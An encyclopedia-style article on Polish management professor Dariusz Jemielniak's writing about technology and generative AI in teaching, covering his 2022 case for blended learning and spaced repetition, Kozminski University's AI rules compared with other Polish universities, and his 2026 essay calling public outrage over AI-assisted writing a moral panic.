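# Dariusz Jemielniak on generative AI in higher education and teaching

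## Before ChatGPT: his 2022 case for technology that supplements teachers

Dariusz Jemielniak (born 1975) is a Polish professor of management who studies how people work together online. He heads a department on networked and digital societies at Kozminski University in Warsaw. He is also a vice-president of the Polish Academy of Sciences and a faculty associate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He still held both posts at the time of *Uczeni oberwali za użycie AI* (2026), an essay about scholars and writers blamed for using AI. His 2014 book *Common Knowledge?* is an ethnography of Wikipedia, and from 2015 to 2025 he sat on the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopedia. He comes to education partly as a businessman. He writes on his website that he founded the most popular Polish online dictionary and the country's largest online service for learning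 English, and in 2013 he co-founded InstaLing, a free vocabulary platform for schools. He has long taken part in the Polish debate on university reform.

Kozminski University is a private business school. Andrzej Koźmiński, who supervised Jemielniak's doctorate, founded it and named it after his own father.

Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Jemielniak's writing on teaching has turned to generative AI, software that produces new text, images or code in response to a request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text. The first problem for universities is assessment, any task a teacher uses to judge what a student knows or can do, because a chatbot can write a student's essay. Some universities have tried AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Others ask students and authors for disclosure,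 a statement of where and how they used AI, or teach AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools well, check their output and know where they fail.

Jemielniak had developed a view of technology in teaching before ChatGPT appeared. He set it out in a chapter for a 2022 report on artificial intelligence by Poland's Educational Research Institute.

### Motivation is the scarce thing

Jemielniak's chapter in *Edukacja cyfrowa* ("Digital education") starts with the pandemic. He writes that habits usually change through decades of small adjustments, not merely because new tools are available. COVID-19 forced nearly everyone to adjust at once, and people also saw how poor the tools were.

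He then asks why e-learning, teaching done entirely through a screen, so often disappoints, even though a live video class looks much like a school lesson and has extra features. He argues that learners lack the motivation to keep studying for months, especially in subjects that don't naturally interest them. They already have access to knowledge, which libraries and Wikipedia provide for free. A teacher therefore helps less by presenting material than by getting students interested and pushing them to master it, which is far easier when everyone is in the same room. He compares this to sport and dieting, where learning the exercises is easier than doing them every week, and to Alcoholics Anonymous, which works through other people.

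By this reasoning, asynchronous courses, with recorded lectures and prepared exercises, should work least well because they leave learners to rely on their own willpower. Synchronous courses, taught live over video, should work somewhat better, but a group bonds less readily on a screen. Jemielniak had seen students join with their cameras off and take little part, though he thought strictly requiring video made the experience more like a classroom.

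Jemielniak's evidence is weaker than his claim that e-learning works *only* for people with very strong inner motivation. He relies on a 2007 study by Rovai, Ponton and colleagues, which found that students in online courses were more intrinsically motivated than students in classroom courses. To support "only", he would need evidence of how much reluctant students learn online, but the study shows just who signs up. The weaker claim, that self-driven people have an easier time with e-learning, is plausible, and one figure supports it indirectly. Few pupils used any digital tool to learn vocabulary, even though free apps were available. *Moja przygoda z InstaLingiem*, Bober's account of using the platform as a language teacher from its first term, gives the share as only about 5%, a figure she credits to Jemielniak.

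His remedy is blended learning, which combines meetings in person with digital exercises. Students must still live near the school, so it loses one great attraction of e-learning, but he writes that it avoids the motivation problem and can work better than traditional teaching. For this he relies on *A Literature Review of the Factors Influencing E‑Learning and Blended Learning*, by Nortvig, Petersen and colleagues (2018), which surveys research in higher education. The example he develops, however, comes from schools and is his own product.

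### InstaLing

Jemielniak discloses in the chapter that he co-created InstaLing, which he says almost half a million pupils use each year. Counts by term are smaller, at more than 140,000 pupils in the first term of 2018/19 and about 200,000 pupils and 8,000 teachers around 2020.

A teacher assigns words to a whole class. Each pupil then logs in at home and reviews about 20 of them by filling gaps in sentences, which takes two to eight minutes according to InstaLing's teacher handbook, *Podręcznik dla nauczyciela*. Each day's set differs from pupil to pupil because it depends on how they did before. InstaLing advises teachers to enter words at least a week before they come up in class, so that lesson time can go to grammar and conversation.

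InstaLing suggests a weekly mark based almost entirely on how many days the pupil practised. Three days earn a 3, four days a 4, and five or more a 5, and only extra vocabulary can raise the mark further. The monthly mark drops the worst week and averages the rest. Speed doesn't count, and a word answered wrongly comes back until the pupil types it correctly. The algorithm schedules the practice, and the teacher motivates pupils to do it by reading out in class who practised and who didn't. InstaLing lists "a tool that will replace the Teacher's work" among the things it is not.

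Even this modest scheme has problems. Some of Bober's pupils hacked the program, though the administrators usually traced and blocked them. She also found that keen pupils had to wait for slow ones, because a class can have only 50 words active at a time and each pupil's individual path stays within that shared set.

Baranowski (2019), in *Teaching English with Insta.Ling Online Platform*, followed 129 biology students at a Warsaw university. In the basic-level group, students who completed more practice sessions memorised more words (r = 0.86). The 23 most diligent students averaged 219 sessions and 516 words over the term, while another 12 averaged 139 sessions and 374 words. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many words they would have learned from paper flashcards. Baranowski also left out six of the original 41 students, who had stopped practising and did not finish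 the course. This small exclusion matters because Jemielniak's argument is about students who stop.

### How the reviews get their dates

InstaLing uses spaced repetition, which means scheduling each review of an item for about the time the learner would forget it. Jemielniak cites Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, who use a standard model of memory, the exponential forgetting curve. If $t$ days have passed since the last review, the probability of still recalling a word is

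$$m(t) = e^{-nt}$$

where $n$ is the forgetting rate. A hard word starts with a high $n$. A right answer multiplies $n$ by $(1-\alpha)$, so the word fades more slowly from then on; a wrong answer multiplies it by $(1+\beta)$.

This example uses a word with a forgetting rate of $n = 0.10$ per day and assumes, for simplicity, that a right answer halves the rate ($\alpha = 0.5$) and a wrong one doubles it ($\beta = 1$). After a week without review, the chance of recalling the word is $e^{-0.7} \approx 0.50$. SuperMemo's *How often should the material be repeated?* gives 90% recall as the default for the company's language courses. If the learner reviews the word whenever the chance of recall drops to that level, the wait before each review is $-\ln(0.9)/n$, or about $0.105/n$ days.

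| Stage | Forgetting rate $n$ | Days until recall falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Word first learned | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| After one right answer | 0.05 | 2.1 |
| After two | 0.025 | 4.2 |
| After three | 0.0125 | 8.4 |

Two short reviews, on about day 1 and day 3, keep the chance of recall on day 7 at 91% instead of 50%. If the pupil then forgets the word at the third review, $n$ goes back up to 0.05 and the word is due for review again in two days.

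In the model, ten right answers in one afternoon do as much good as ten spread over a month, but laboratory studies show that cramming is less effective. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They kept the simple version because the mathematics otherwise becomes very hard, and because letting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary over time didn't improve predictions on their data.

Their main result also casts some doubt on waiting to review a word until it is nearly forgotten. They assigned a penalty to forgetting and to each review, then looked for the schedule with the lowest total penalty, which turned out to have no threshold. The best rate of reviewing is proportional to $1 - m(t)$, where $m(t)$ is the probability of recall. A word at 50% recall should therefore come up five times as often as one at 90%, but even the 90% word should come up occasionally. They tested this on two weeks of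 records from the language app Duolingo, about 12 million study sessions. Users often ignore the app's suggested review times, so some had happened to practise close to the new schedule, while others had come closer to a threshold rule or to evenly spaced reviews. Those who practised close to the new schedule forgot more slowly. Nobody assigned these learners to a schedule, and two weeks is short for a study of memory, so the result is only suggestive.

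Jemielniak describes InstaLing's algorithm as consistent with this research. But he says the program skips words the pupil almost certainly knows and repeats those that are troublesome or close to being forgotten, which sounds closer to the threshold rule that did worse. It is hard to be sure because, as Baranowski notes, the algorithm is a company secret, although *Podstawy naukowe*, InstaLing's page on the program's scientific basis, mentions in-house research on tens of millions of review series.

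The limit that Jemielniak does admit is a different one. InstaLing works out *when* a pupil should see a word again but treats every word alike. Fitting the vocabulary itself to each learner would, he thought, take machine learning. (Tabibian and colleagues had already gone part of the way, by estimating a separate starting rate for each word from data.)

### What he expected from AI

This is where AI enters the chapter, and he had three uses in mind.

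One was the individual learning path, much more detailed than InstaLing could offer. His example was Squirrel AI, a leading Chinese platform for schoolchildren that adds machine learning to spaced repetition. He found it interesting that the company also offered live online teaching to keep pupils motivated, as his own theory would predict.

Automatic grading was another, and he described it in stronger terms, as a possible radical upheaval in schools. The TOEFL, a widely used English test, had for some years relied on machine learning for part of its scoring. He wrote that the software could give both essays and speech a quite accurate *preliminary* mark because it had a huge stock of graded answers to learn from. His source is the test maker's own guide for candidates, which shows that the practice existed but offers little evidence of how well it worked.

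The last was learning by doing. GitHub Copilot, then new, suggested pieces of code while a programmer typed. Jemielniak saw it as a cheap substitute for private tutoring that would let a beginner go from the basics to real projects very quickly, because it would propose correct solutions along the way. He called the idea extremely promising but thought the product was still too simple to judge. He did not discuss the risk that a student might accept every suggestion and learn nothing, although his own account of motivation implies that risk.

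By 2026, language models can write whole working programs, which exceeds the technical side of the Copilot forecast. Whether students learn more or less with their help is now a question for experiments. A general chatbot can also grade an essay without an archive of graded scripts for that exam, though that doesn't mean its grade should count. The forecast about individual learning paths is harder to judge. A chatbot adapts its explanation to the person asking, but it responds only when asked. A plan of study that brings a bored pupil back every day for a term is still closer to what InstaLing does with a teacher's involvement.

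He also said at the time that nobody could tell how fast AI would spread in schools, because of flawed data sets and a narrow idea of what education is. Bober reports that Jemielniak went further in his talks, saying that technology would largely replace the traditional teacher, but never in relationships and motivation. The chapter says only that digital education will supplement ordinary teaching rather than replace it, "at least in the medium term".

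### Who owns the course

The other half of the chapter is about business and is gloomier for universities. In 2021 Harvard and MIT decided to sell edX, the course platform they had built together, for $800 million. Jemielniak read the sale as the end of a model in which elite universities made good online courses on partly non-commercial terms and controlled the diplomas. He expected universities to keep producing the content while companies such as Coursera controlled its distribution. Harvard or Stanford could accept this because students would seek them out anyway, but lesser-known universities would come to depend on distributors that also sold their own courses.

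DataCamp, which teaches programming, already issued its own certificates. Jemielniak could not say what they were worth to employers, but job seekers evidently found them useful. He expected universities to gradually lose their hold on the MBA and other postgraduate courses, and to lose it faster once machines could translate lectures live, which he thought was a few years away. He called this a direct threat to national universities that sell such programmes, as Kozminski, a private business school, does.

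Jemielniak favored a European solution over a Polish one. He wanted countries to align their curricula, mainly in the sciences and much less in the humanities, because learning platforms pay off at scale and millions of pupils can use the same material even if each follows an individual path. Aligned curricula would create a market big enough for European firms to compete in. Otherwise, he argued, schools would end up with American or Chinese systems that collect data on pupils and fit local culture badly.

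One of his closing forecasts was that virtual and augmented reality would make remote classes feel so much like being there that the distinction between live e-learning and the classroom would lose its importance. This fits poorly with the rest, because it would remove much of the case for the teacher's physical presence. He consistently expected recorded courses to keep growing, but mostly among people who can motivate themselves.

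## 2023 to 2025: banning or integrating chatbots, and the rules at Kozminski

In 2022 Jemielniak wrote about AI mostly as something schools would choose to adopt, such as a learning platform or a grading system, but ChatGPT reached students directly. A hundred million people tried it in its first two months, according to Universitas' *ChatGPT is more of a toy than a danger to universities*, an interview with an official of the European University Association. PTI's *Czatbot z siodmej klasy* (2023), an article from the Polish Information Processing Society, describes a student who got the highest possible mark for work written by ChatGPT and a middling one for his own. This is one student's story, but it shows why teachers stopped trusting the take-home essay.

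### Forbid it, permit it or teach with it

A university that bans chatbots cannot watch students write at home, so it must either check for machine-written text afterwards or assess students in a room with a teacher. PTI reports that before the end of 2022, several Australian universities announced that students would take oral exams or write essays by hand in class, and lecturers at University College London did the same. Supervised assessment makes marks trustworthy again, but it rules out the long researched essay, which students cannot write by hand in two hours.

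A university that permits chatbots with disclosure can keep assigning long essays. But a student who expects a lower mark for admitting to AI use has a reason to hide it, so the university will probably also want some kind of check.

A teacher can also build the chatbot into the course, for example by having students find the mistakes in its answer. This teaches AI literacy, but it reveals less about what a student can do alone. Hardy (2023) argued in an April guide from the University of Warsaw, *Przewodnik po AI w edukacji, czyli wszystko co musisz wiedzieć (na start)*, that teaching had to adapt to AI rather than ignore it. By July, an association of 24 British universities, including Oxford and Cambridge, had promised to help students and staff learn AI skills and to adapt teaching and assessment. Kaczmarczyk (2024) describes these commitments as relatively general in *Regulatory Frameworks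 for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

A university can mix these approaches by forbidding chatbots in exams, allowing them in theses and having students practise with them in seminars. Kozminski's rules are a mixture of this kind.

Jemielniak is not known to have argued for or against classroom bans in these years. His 2022 argument about motivation doesn't make his position clear either, since a chatbot could help a bored student start the work or do all of it for them. He published two co-written books during this period.

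### A book with education in the title

Cambridge University Press published the first of them, *Strategizing AI in Business and Education*, online on 21 March 2023. Jemielniak wrote it with Aleksandra Przegalińska, Kozminski's vice-rector for international cooperation and his co-author on *Collaborative Society* (2020). Przegalinska and Jemielniak (2023) set out to describe the state of AI while avoiding both "rose-colored utopia" and "hyper-apocalyptic gloom". They seem to have written most of the book before ChatGPT's release. The language model they discuss and use is GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI system, and the picture that opens the introduction dates from 29 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

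They call their position technorealism, the view that neither doomsday scenarios in the style of the *Terminator* films nor utopian ones are much use for understanding what is happening. As part of their case, they cite a 2019 article for the claim that almost half of the firms calling themselves AI companies had little to do with AI, and they conclude that managers need to learn to read such claims critically. This is sensible advice about hype, but it is less help to a teacher who already knows that the chatbot works and wants to know whether to allow it.

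Their second theme is the democratisation of AI. They place AI between a few dominant technology companies that encourage the use of "black box" models and an effort to make algorithms as open as possible. They also distinguish democratisation from access. A student who can type a question into a chatbot has access, but she can't inspect the model or influence how its owner changes it. They expect AI to eventually become as ordinary as the internet, which no longer gives firms an advantage just for using it.

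The third theme is collaboration. Przegalińska and Jemielniak assume that the future lies in people and AI working together rather than in automating jobs, and they apply this to managerial work. Applying it to a degree course would need further argument. A company wants a good report and may not care how much of it a machine drafted, while a teacher usually doesn't need the report and sets it to find out what the student has learned.

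The book makes very few claims about education, at least in its framing. The publisher's summary covers only business and how society receives AI. None of the nine chapters listed in the contents of the Polish edition, *AI w strategii* (2023), is about education. The Polish edition gives the English original a different title, *Artificial Intelligence and Business Strategy*, which also leaves education out. In the introduction, Przegalińska and Jemielniak mention education once, between finance and health care in a list of fields where people already use AI, which gives no basis for a policy on student essays.

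Each chapter of the book begins with a summary by an OpenAI tool. A version of GPT-3 that they had adapted also wrote some passages in the chapters, which they set in a different font. They reviewed, edited and updated the generated text so that they could take responsibility for the final version, though they sometimes quoted GPT-3 verbatim. The closing part explains how they trained and used the model, and includes a reading list that GPT-3 recommended. The Polish edition also credits its cover image to the image generator Midjourney, prompted by Jemielniak.

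By early 2023 Jemielniak had endorsed a demanding form of disclosure that shows readers which passages AI generated. But he and Przegalińska were established scholars writing about AI and had little to lose by admitting that they used it, unlike a student awaiting a grade.

### What Kozminski told its lecturers

His university had published recommendations a few weeks before the book came out. The English text (Kozminski University, 2023) is dated 14 February and covers generators of text, images, audio and video. A second English version, dated 12 June 2023, has nearly the same content under a heading addressed to lecturers. But Wozniak (2024) gives the date as March 2023 in *Zasady korzystania z generatywnej SI*, a comparison of Polish universities' rules. Kozminski was early by any of these dates. In Wozniak's comparison, the University of Gdańsk and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków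 follow in July and the University of Warsaw in December.

The university issued the recommendations in its own name and did not say who drafted them. The announcement quotes only the rector, Grzegorz Mazurek, and Przegalińska. Mazurek expected such tools to stay and said the future belonged to people who could use them responsibly and think critically. Przegalińska said the recommendations should encourage good practice and also "define the boundaries". The announcement does not mention Jemielniak, and his Kozminski University staff profile, *Prof. Dariusz Jemielniak*, lists no post in the university's management. Przegalińska connects the book with the rules, but that is not evidence that Jemielniak helped write them.

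The recommendations start from honesty and transparency, and anyone who uses a generator must mark accurately where it helped. They don't prescribe a format, so a footnote, a note at the front or the book's change of font would all seem to comply.

**Critical thinking.** Under the policy, lecturers should be open to ChatGPT and use it in assignments, group projects and classwork. The aim is to improve students' critical thinking and find out where the tools are useful in study and at work.

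**Research.** Students may use ChatGPT in the research process as long as they work independently and are open about the tool.

Lecturers should warn students that ChatGPT makes mistakes and can produce biased or offensive material. The university adds that ChatGPT's answers can be hard to verify and that students must check them before using them in scholarly work. It also promotes varied sources, which students need because asking the chatbot again does little to verify its answers.

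Under the recommendations, lecturers should choose forms of exam that properly test knowledge, skills and social competence, given the harm that AI tools might do. The recommendations don't specify a form, so a lecturer could go back to oral exams or keep the essay.

The university promotes AI detectors for diploma projects and other written assignments, and it wants a way to check written work at random. The recommendations don't say what should happen when a detector flags a text, which is a separate problem from how accurate the detectors are.

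Text that ChatGPT generates does not count as the student's independent work in the thesis or in smaller assignments.

The last item on the university's list, which concerns staff more than students, is a plan to build a shared store of knowledge about these tools and a platform for exchanging experience.

The marking rule and the rule on independent work are hard to combine. If a student puts three paragraphs by ChatGPT into a thesis and marks all three, she has been honest, but the paragraphs are not her independent work. The recommendations don't say whether this lowers her grade, or whether she has to replace the paragraphs or may leave them in. If she writes the paragraphs herself and asks ChatGPT to improve the style, she should presumably mark that too, since the generator helped, but it is unclear whether the result is now "generated" content. Students who can't predict the consequences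 of disclosure have a reason to avoid it, so a lecturer who wants honest marking would need to settle these cases in advance.

### More detailed rules elsewhere

In February 2024 Kaczmarczyk reviewed the rules of nine Polish universities. Most others had none. Kozminski's took up one page. The longest, at five pages, came from the Warsaw School of Economics, a public university, which sorted uses of AI into "permitted" and "not permitted" in ten areas:

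- coming up with ideas
- acquiring knowledge and reviewing literature
- writing
- operations on text
- creating graphics
- programming
- data analysis
- economic and mathematical modelling
- AI as a subject of research
- reporting the use of AI

A scheme like this deals better with a student who wants her style improved, because it treats writing and operations on text separately and sets limits for each. But it becomes outdated faster. A list of permitted uses from early 2024 gives little guidance on AI agents that can carry out a whole project, while Kozminski's demand for honest marking still makes sense for them. Kozminski's page states a principle that each lecturer has to turn into rules for a course.

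Other universities filled some of the gaps in different ways.

| University | Length | What students are told | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozminski | 1 page | Mark where AI helped; work independently | Detectors, random checks |
| Warsaw School of Economics | 5 pages | Permitted and forbidden uses in ten areas | Rules on reporting AI use |
| Gdańsk | 1.5 pages | Disclose AI content and answer for it personally | Random use of detectors |
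| Adam Mickiewicz, Poznań | 3 pages | Disclose the tools, for instance in the introduction; the lecturer may set other rules | Detectors |
| Wrocław University of Economics and Business | 1 page | Separate rules for theses and for teaching | Stress on the lecturer's autonomy |

The University of Gdańsk spells out personal responsibility, but Kozminski's list omits it, although Przegalińska and Jemielniak had accepted it for their own book. In addition to a mark in the text, Adam Mickiewicz University (UAM) requires students to describe how they used the system and to examine its output critically.

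On detectors, Kozminski's rules differ most sharply from those in Poznań University of Economics and Business' *The use of generative artificial intelligence in the teaching process*. Under the Poznań rules, a supervisor may not treat a detector's result as proof that a student used AI. References to publications that don't exist may count as evidence, and the supervisor can then refuse the thesis and ask for a revision. This is a better rule than Kozminski's because anyone can look up a reference, while a student has no good way to rebut a detector's score.

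Kaczmarczyk divides the universities into a restrictive group, mainly in Warsaw, and a liberal one, mainly universities of economics. The restrictive group states explicitly what is allowed and stresses detectors and random checks. The liberal group stresses openness, critical thinking and the lecturer's autonomy. Kozminski, a business school in Warsaw, fits both descriptions because it has an open attitude in class and uses detectors for written work. Kaczmarczyk also records in her table that Kozminski's rules don't refer specifically to final theses, which is slightly inaccurate because the rule on detectors names diploma projects.

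It isn't clear how much of this wording reached students. In a 2023 survey that Kaczmarczyk cites, 68% of respondents planned to use generative AI in their studies, some of them to write their final papers. Another survey, from February 2024, found that students were unaware of their university's rules on AI and didn't look for them. If Kozminski's students were similar, a lecturer who explained the marking rule in class probably did more to inform them than the published page did.

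### The 2025 guide for academics

Jemielniak's next book on the subject was about universities. *Using AI in Academic Writing and Research* (Haber, Przegalińska and colleagues, 2025), which he and Artur Kurasiński co-authored, is a 147-page practical guide. The publisher recommends it to researchers and educators "eager to integrate AI into their work" and promises help with grant proposals, research and personalised learning. In 2022, personalised learning was already one of Jemielniak's hopes for AI.

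This puts him on the side of integration, at least for scholars. The chapter titles also suggest this. Haber and colleagues cover writing and publishing with generative AI, data analysis and presentations, and later regulation and ethics in academia. These are mostly tasks for people who already have a degree and are responsible for the results under their own name. A lecturer could use a good deal of the guide to teach AI literacy. But a scholar could recommend these tools to colleagues and still not let first-year students write graded essays with them.

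## December 2026: judge the text and the author's honesty, not the tool

In December 2026 Jemielniak defended scholars and writers whom the public had attacked for using AI. His essay *Czart zwany chatem, czyli ile jest warte pisanie z pomocą AI* (roughly "A devil called chat, or what writing with AI is worth") appeared in the weekly *Polityka* on 1 December and on the science site Pulsar a day later. He argues that whether an author used AI doesn't determine whether the text is good.

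### The folk devil

He calls the outcry a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described the idea in the early 1970s, using the British reaction to mods and rockers, two rival youth subcultures. In Jemielniak's retelling, a moral panic follows a fixed sequence. A "folk devil" appears, and the community unites against him. Its reaction outgrows any proven harm, then subsides, and people look for something new to be indignant about. Today, he writes, the folk devil is anyone accused of writing with a language model.

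A moral panic can start from real harm. Disproportion makes it a panic, so each of his cases has to show a reaction bigger than the offence.

Jerry Falade's case fits best. By Jemielniak's account, Minotaur Books offered more than $2 million for Falade's first crime novel after an auction among 14 publishers. An editor then read objections from a popular anonymous account on X and began to have doubts. Falade denies the accusation and nobody has published any evidence, but in July his literary agency withdrew the book and the deal fell through. Suspicion was enough to end the deal, but proven AI use could still matter, because a publisher might have the author's promise that he wrote the book unaided.

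Olga Tokarczuk, the Polish Nobel laureate in literature, was criticized for something milder, talking over plots and ideas with a model. Jemielniak uses her case to show that people get angry even when nobody claims that a machine wrote the book.

A scandal over a Polish report is a harder case for him, because he agrees that the author did something wrong.

### The report on Poland's brand

*Polaków portret własny* ("A self-portrait of the Poles") is a 26-page report on Poland's national brand. The think tank Marka Polska published it under the name of its president, Barbara Mróz-Gorgoń, a professor at Wrocław University of Economics and Business. The report became a scandal in August 2026, three weeks after the government put her in charge of promoting Poland's brand.

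Jemielniak says she was evidently negligent. The report places Katowice, a southern city, in the north, and presents "chlebowość" ("breadness") as wisdom, without quotation marks or context. He writes that anyone would catch such things on a first reading, if anyone read the report at all. He complains that the public was outraged mainly because "ChatGPT wrote it" and because it had supposedly cost 200,000 zł (about €46,000).

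He is largely right about the money. The headline of Rzeczpospolita's *200 tys. zł od ministerstwa za raport wygenerowany przez AI* (2026) makes this accusation, but the article also prints the sport and tourism ministry's denial. The ministry had hired an association to prepare a tourism strategy and accepted its accounts for 179,738.19 zł, but said the report was not part of that contract. Wirtualna Polska's *Sprawa głośnego raportu. Jest oświadczenie stowarzyszenia* (2026) reports that the association agreed, though it confirmed that Mróz-Gorgoń had led the content and research side of the project. According to Wirtualna Polska's *"Polaków portret własny". Media o szczegółach sprawy głośnego raportu* (2026), *Gazeta Wyborcza* also found that the ministry had neither ordered nor paid for the report.

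Jemielniak puts the cost of the whole project higher, at about 222,000 zł. The two figures may be compatible, since the ministry only co-financed the work.

Still, the critics had a reason to connect the report with public money. Notes from Poland (2026) points out that the report's cover carried the ministry's logo and that a note inside described it as part of a project the ministry co-financed. A deputy minister also attended its launch in November 2025, which took place at Kozminski University, Jemielniak's employer, with the rector in the audience. Jemielniak leaves out his university's link to the launch when he discusses the case. Press accounts don't connect him with the event, but the link was worth mentioning.

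The summary that *Polityka* printed above the essay complains that people seldom asked what the criticised texts were worth. For this report, that is wrong. Rzeczpospolita spent most of its article on the errors:

- After footnote 3 came footnote 41, then 517, and some footnotes were empty.
- The details of how many interviews there were, how long they took and where they happened contradicted one another.
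- Without giving a source, the author claimed that 95% of young Poles speak fluent English.
- She relied on *Doing Business*, a report that had not appeared for five years.
- English words turned up with Polish endings, as in "historii sufferingu" ("the history of suffering").

The newspaper then treated the errors, along with online AI detector results, as signs that a machine had written the text. So the critics looked at the text's quality to work out what tool she had used.

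### How much of it was panic

Mróz-Gorgoń resigned on 21 August, after just over three weeks in office. Rzeczpospolita's *Marka Polska pod lupą prokuratury* (2026) describes the investigation that prosecutors opened in September. Police searched her home a week after it opened. In October she told the broadcaster TVN24 that in the first days she had received a very unpleasant text message or email every six minutes on average. Rzeczpospolita's *Barbara Mróz-Gorgoń przerwała milczenie ws. głośnego raportu* (2026) summarises that interview.

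The messages look like a moral panic, but the resignation doesn't. An official whose job is Poland's image had put her name to a text that misplaced two large Polish cities, which would be embarrassing whoever had drafted it. In the criminal investigation, prosecutors suspect that someone submitted unreliable documents and misled the ministry about the scope of the work, and they are also looking at the official who approved the accounts. The investigation isn't about AI, and Rzeczpospolita mentions no charges. Rzeczpospolita's *Przeszukanie u byłej pełnomocniczki rządu* (2026) reports that a disciplinary officer at her university is examining whether she broke the standards of research integrity. Jemielniak also considers an author's integrity a legitimate question.

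Party politics also makes the case harder to interpret. Prime Minister Donald Tusk had presented her to the press himself, and the main opposition party, Law and Justice, called for her to go and asked prosecutors to step in. If a careless human assistant had written the same report, it would probably have caused a scandal too, though perhaps a smaller one. Only the difference in size between the two scandals would count as a panic about AI, and nobody can measure that difference.

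### Three questions and one condition

Jemielniak thinks these rows run together questions that need separate answers. Did the author use AI? Is the result any good? And did the author keep to the agreed rules and tell the truth when declaring AI use? A yes to the question about AI doesn't decide the one about quality, and an honest author can still write a bad text. Applied to these three cases, the questions come out like this:

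| Case | Did the author use AI? | Is the result good? | Rules and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polaków portret własny* | Yes; the extent is in dispute | No | Her university is investigating |
| Tokarczuk | Yes, to talk over plots and ideas | He expects her books to remain her own | He mentions no broken rule |
| Falade | He denies it; no public evidence | 14 publishers took part in the auction | Depends on what he promised |

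The separation is useful. It shows, for instance, that the Falade case turns on a missing fact and the Polish report on a bad text. It also leaves room for rules that forbid AI outright, since an author who agrees to such a rule and breaks it fails on honesty however good the text is. (A student's essay is a different matter, because the teacher wants to know who did the work.)

Jemielniak says Tokarczuk may use AI as much as she likes, provided she stays "at the helm", an approach he credits to the entrepreneur Aureliusz Górski, who calls it Human+AI. He argues that outstanding writing departs skilfully from the standard, while a model learns from what is typical. He says he will stop buying her books if she starts writing things he could get from his own AI subscription, and he expects the market to settle the matter faster than people passing judgement online.

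He doesn't say exactly how much control a person needs to be at the helm. A novelist who asks for ten plot ideas and rejects nine presumably has enough. If she accepts whole chapters and changes a few words, she presumably doesn't, but most real cases will fall somewhere between. Someone who hasn't read a text, though, can't be in charge of it. Mróz-Gorgoń says that the published document was a rough draft, which went online by mistake in place of a slide presentation with the same title and cover. She says she was rushing on to other work and didn't check her website. In August she said that AI had helped only with transcription, summaries and editing; in October she mentioned style and arranging the bibliography. Even if all of this is true, nobody was in charge of the text when it was published.

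The appeal to the market works only if buyers notice and dislike typical writing, and the experiment Jemielniak turns to next suggests that many don't.

### What a label does to a poem

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published the experiment in 2024. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the living American poet Dorothea Lasky. They kept the first five results for each poet, however bad, and set them beside five of the poet's own poems that were not among the best known. Davis (2024) describes this procedure in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* and criticises how people interpreted the results.

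In one part of the study, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a single poet and five imitations, and guessed which were which. They were right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*. Jemielniak relies on the other part, in which 696 different people rated poems on 14 qualities such as rhythm and originality. The researchers told a third of them that AI had written the poems, told another third that humans had, and told the rest nothing, but every group read a mixture. People told the poems were by humans rated them higher than people told they were by AI, regardless of who had written them. Those told nothing rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on average.

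Jemielniak reports this correctly, including that the readers were amateurs (about 90% of them read poetry a few times a year or less). He simplifies when he writes that the label "AI" was enough to bring the ratings down. The gap was between readers who expected AI and readers who expected a human, so part of it may be a bonus for supposedly human work.

His conclusion goes further than the data. He writes that readers reward a text according to the story of how much work went into it. But readers rated the poems' qualities, not how much work they thought had gone into them, and they could value a human poem for other reasons. One participant dismissed a real T. S. Eliot poem because it made no sense and didn't seem to come from someone with feelings. That participant cared about feeling, and a poem can express a good deal of feeling even if it took little work to write.

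The blind ratings also don't show that readers judge quality well once the label is gone. Porter and Machery suggest that people preferred the AI poems partly because they are easier to understand. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts this explanation but thinks the poems are terrible. They are also so uniform that a simple rule about stanzas and rhymes would sort about 88% of the collection correctly. He compares the experiment with one the critic I. A. Richards ran on his students in the 1920s. Some students who weren't told who wrote the poems praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes and responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. More experience might help, though Porter and Machery found no measurable advantage for participants who had it.

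Readers can prefer AI's wording in science too. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals with AI-written alternatives, and chose the AI's version in 61.8% of 1,049 comparisons. This is decent evidence about titles, which are partly meant to appeal to readers, but not about whether the papers are right.

For science, Jemielniak proposes better tests than readers' taste, namely data, code, peer review and replication. He writes that anyone who asks instead how many hours the author spent at the keyboard is giving up the best tools science has. This is convincing where the materials exist and somebody checks them, but less so for the Polish report. Mróz-Gorgoń maintains that the research was sound, but when TVN24 asked about 180 hours of workshop recordings, she said that not all of them had survived, though the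 transcripts had. Readers cannot tell from the report's 26 pages alone whether its conclusions match what people said in those workshops. To judge that, they have to know how the text was produced, including how AI was used to summarise the material.

### Disgust and status

Jemielniak also tries to explain why the reaction is so physical. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is nearly indistinguishable from a human and they feel revulsion instead. This dip is called the uncanny valley, and Jemielniak hypothesizes that prose now has one too. He points to the phrase "AI slop", which expresses disgust. He argues that people shrug at bad texts, which have always existed, but are disgusted by texts that are *almost* good, being fluent, eager to please, tidy and slightly off the point.

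His own examples don't support this hypothesis well. The news site naTemat compared the report with the worst kind of AI slop in *"Polaków portret własny" jest tragikomiczny*, and that report was neither fluent nor tidy. In the poetry experiment, readers who didn't know the source liked the machine's poems better. The ratings dropped because of what readers had heard about the author, whereas Mori's valley concerns people's reactions to what they see. The hypothesis could still be true of readers in 2026, who have had far more practice in spotting a chatbot's habits. Testing it would mean giving readers unlabelled texts that range from clumsy machine prose to good human prose, and checking whether the ratings dip just before the human end.

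He also gives an explanation he calls symbolic. Cleverness and invention are less scarce than they used to be. He compares them with diamonds: once synthetic stones became chemically indistinguishable from natural ones, their wholesale price fell by about 90% from 2018, according to De Beers.

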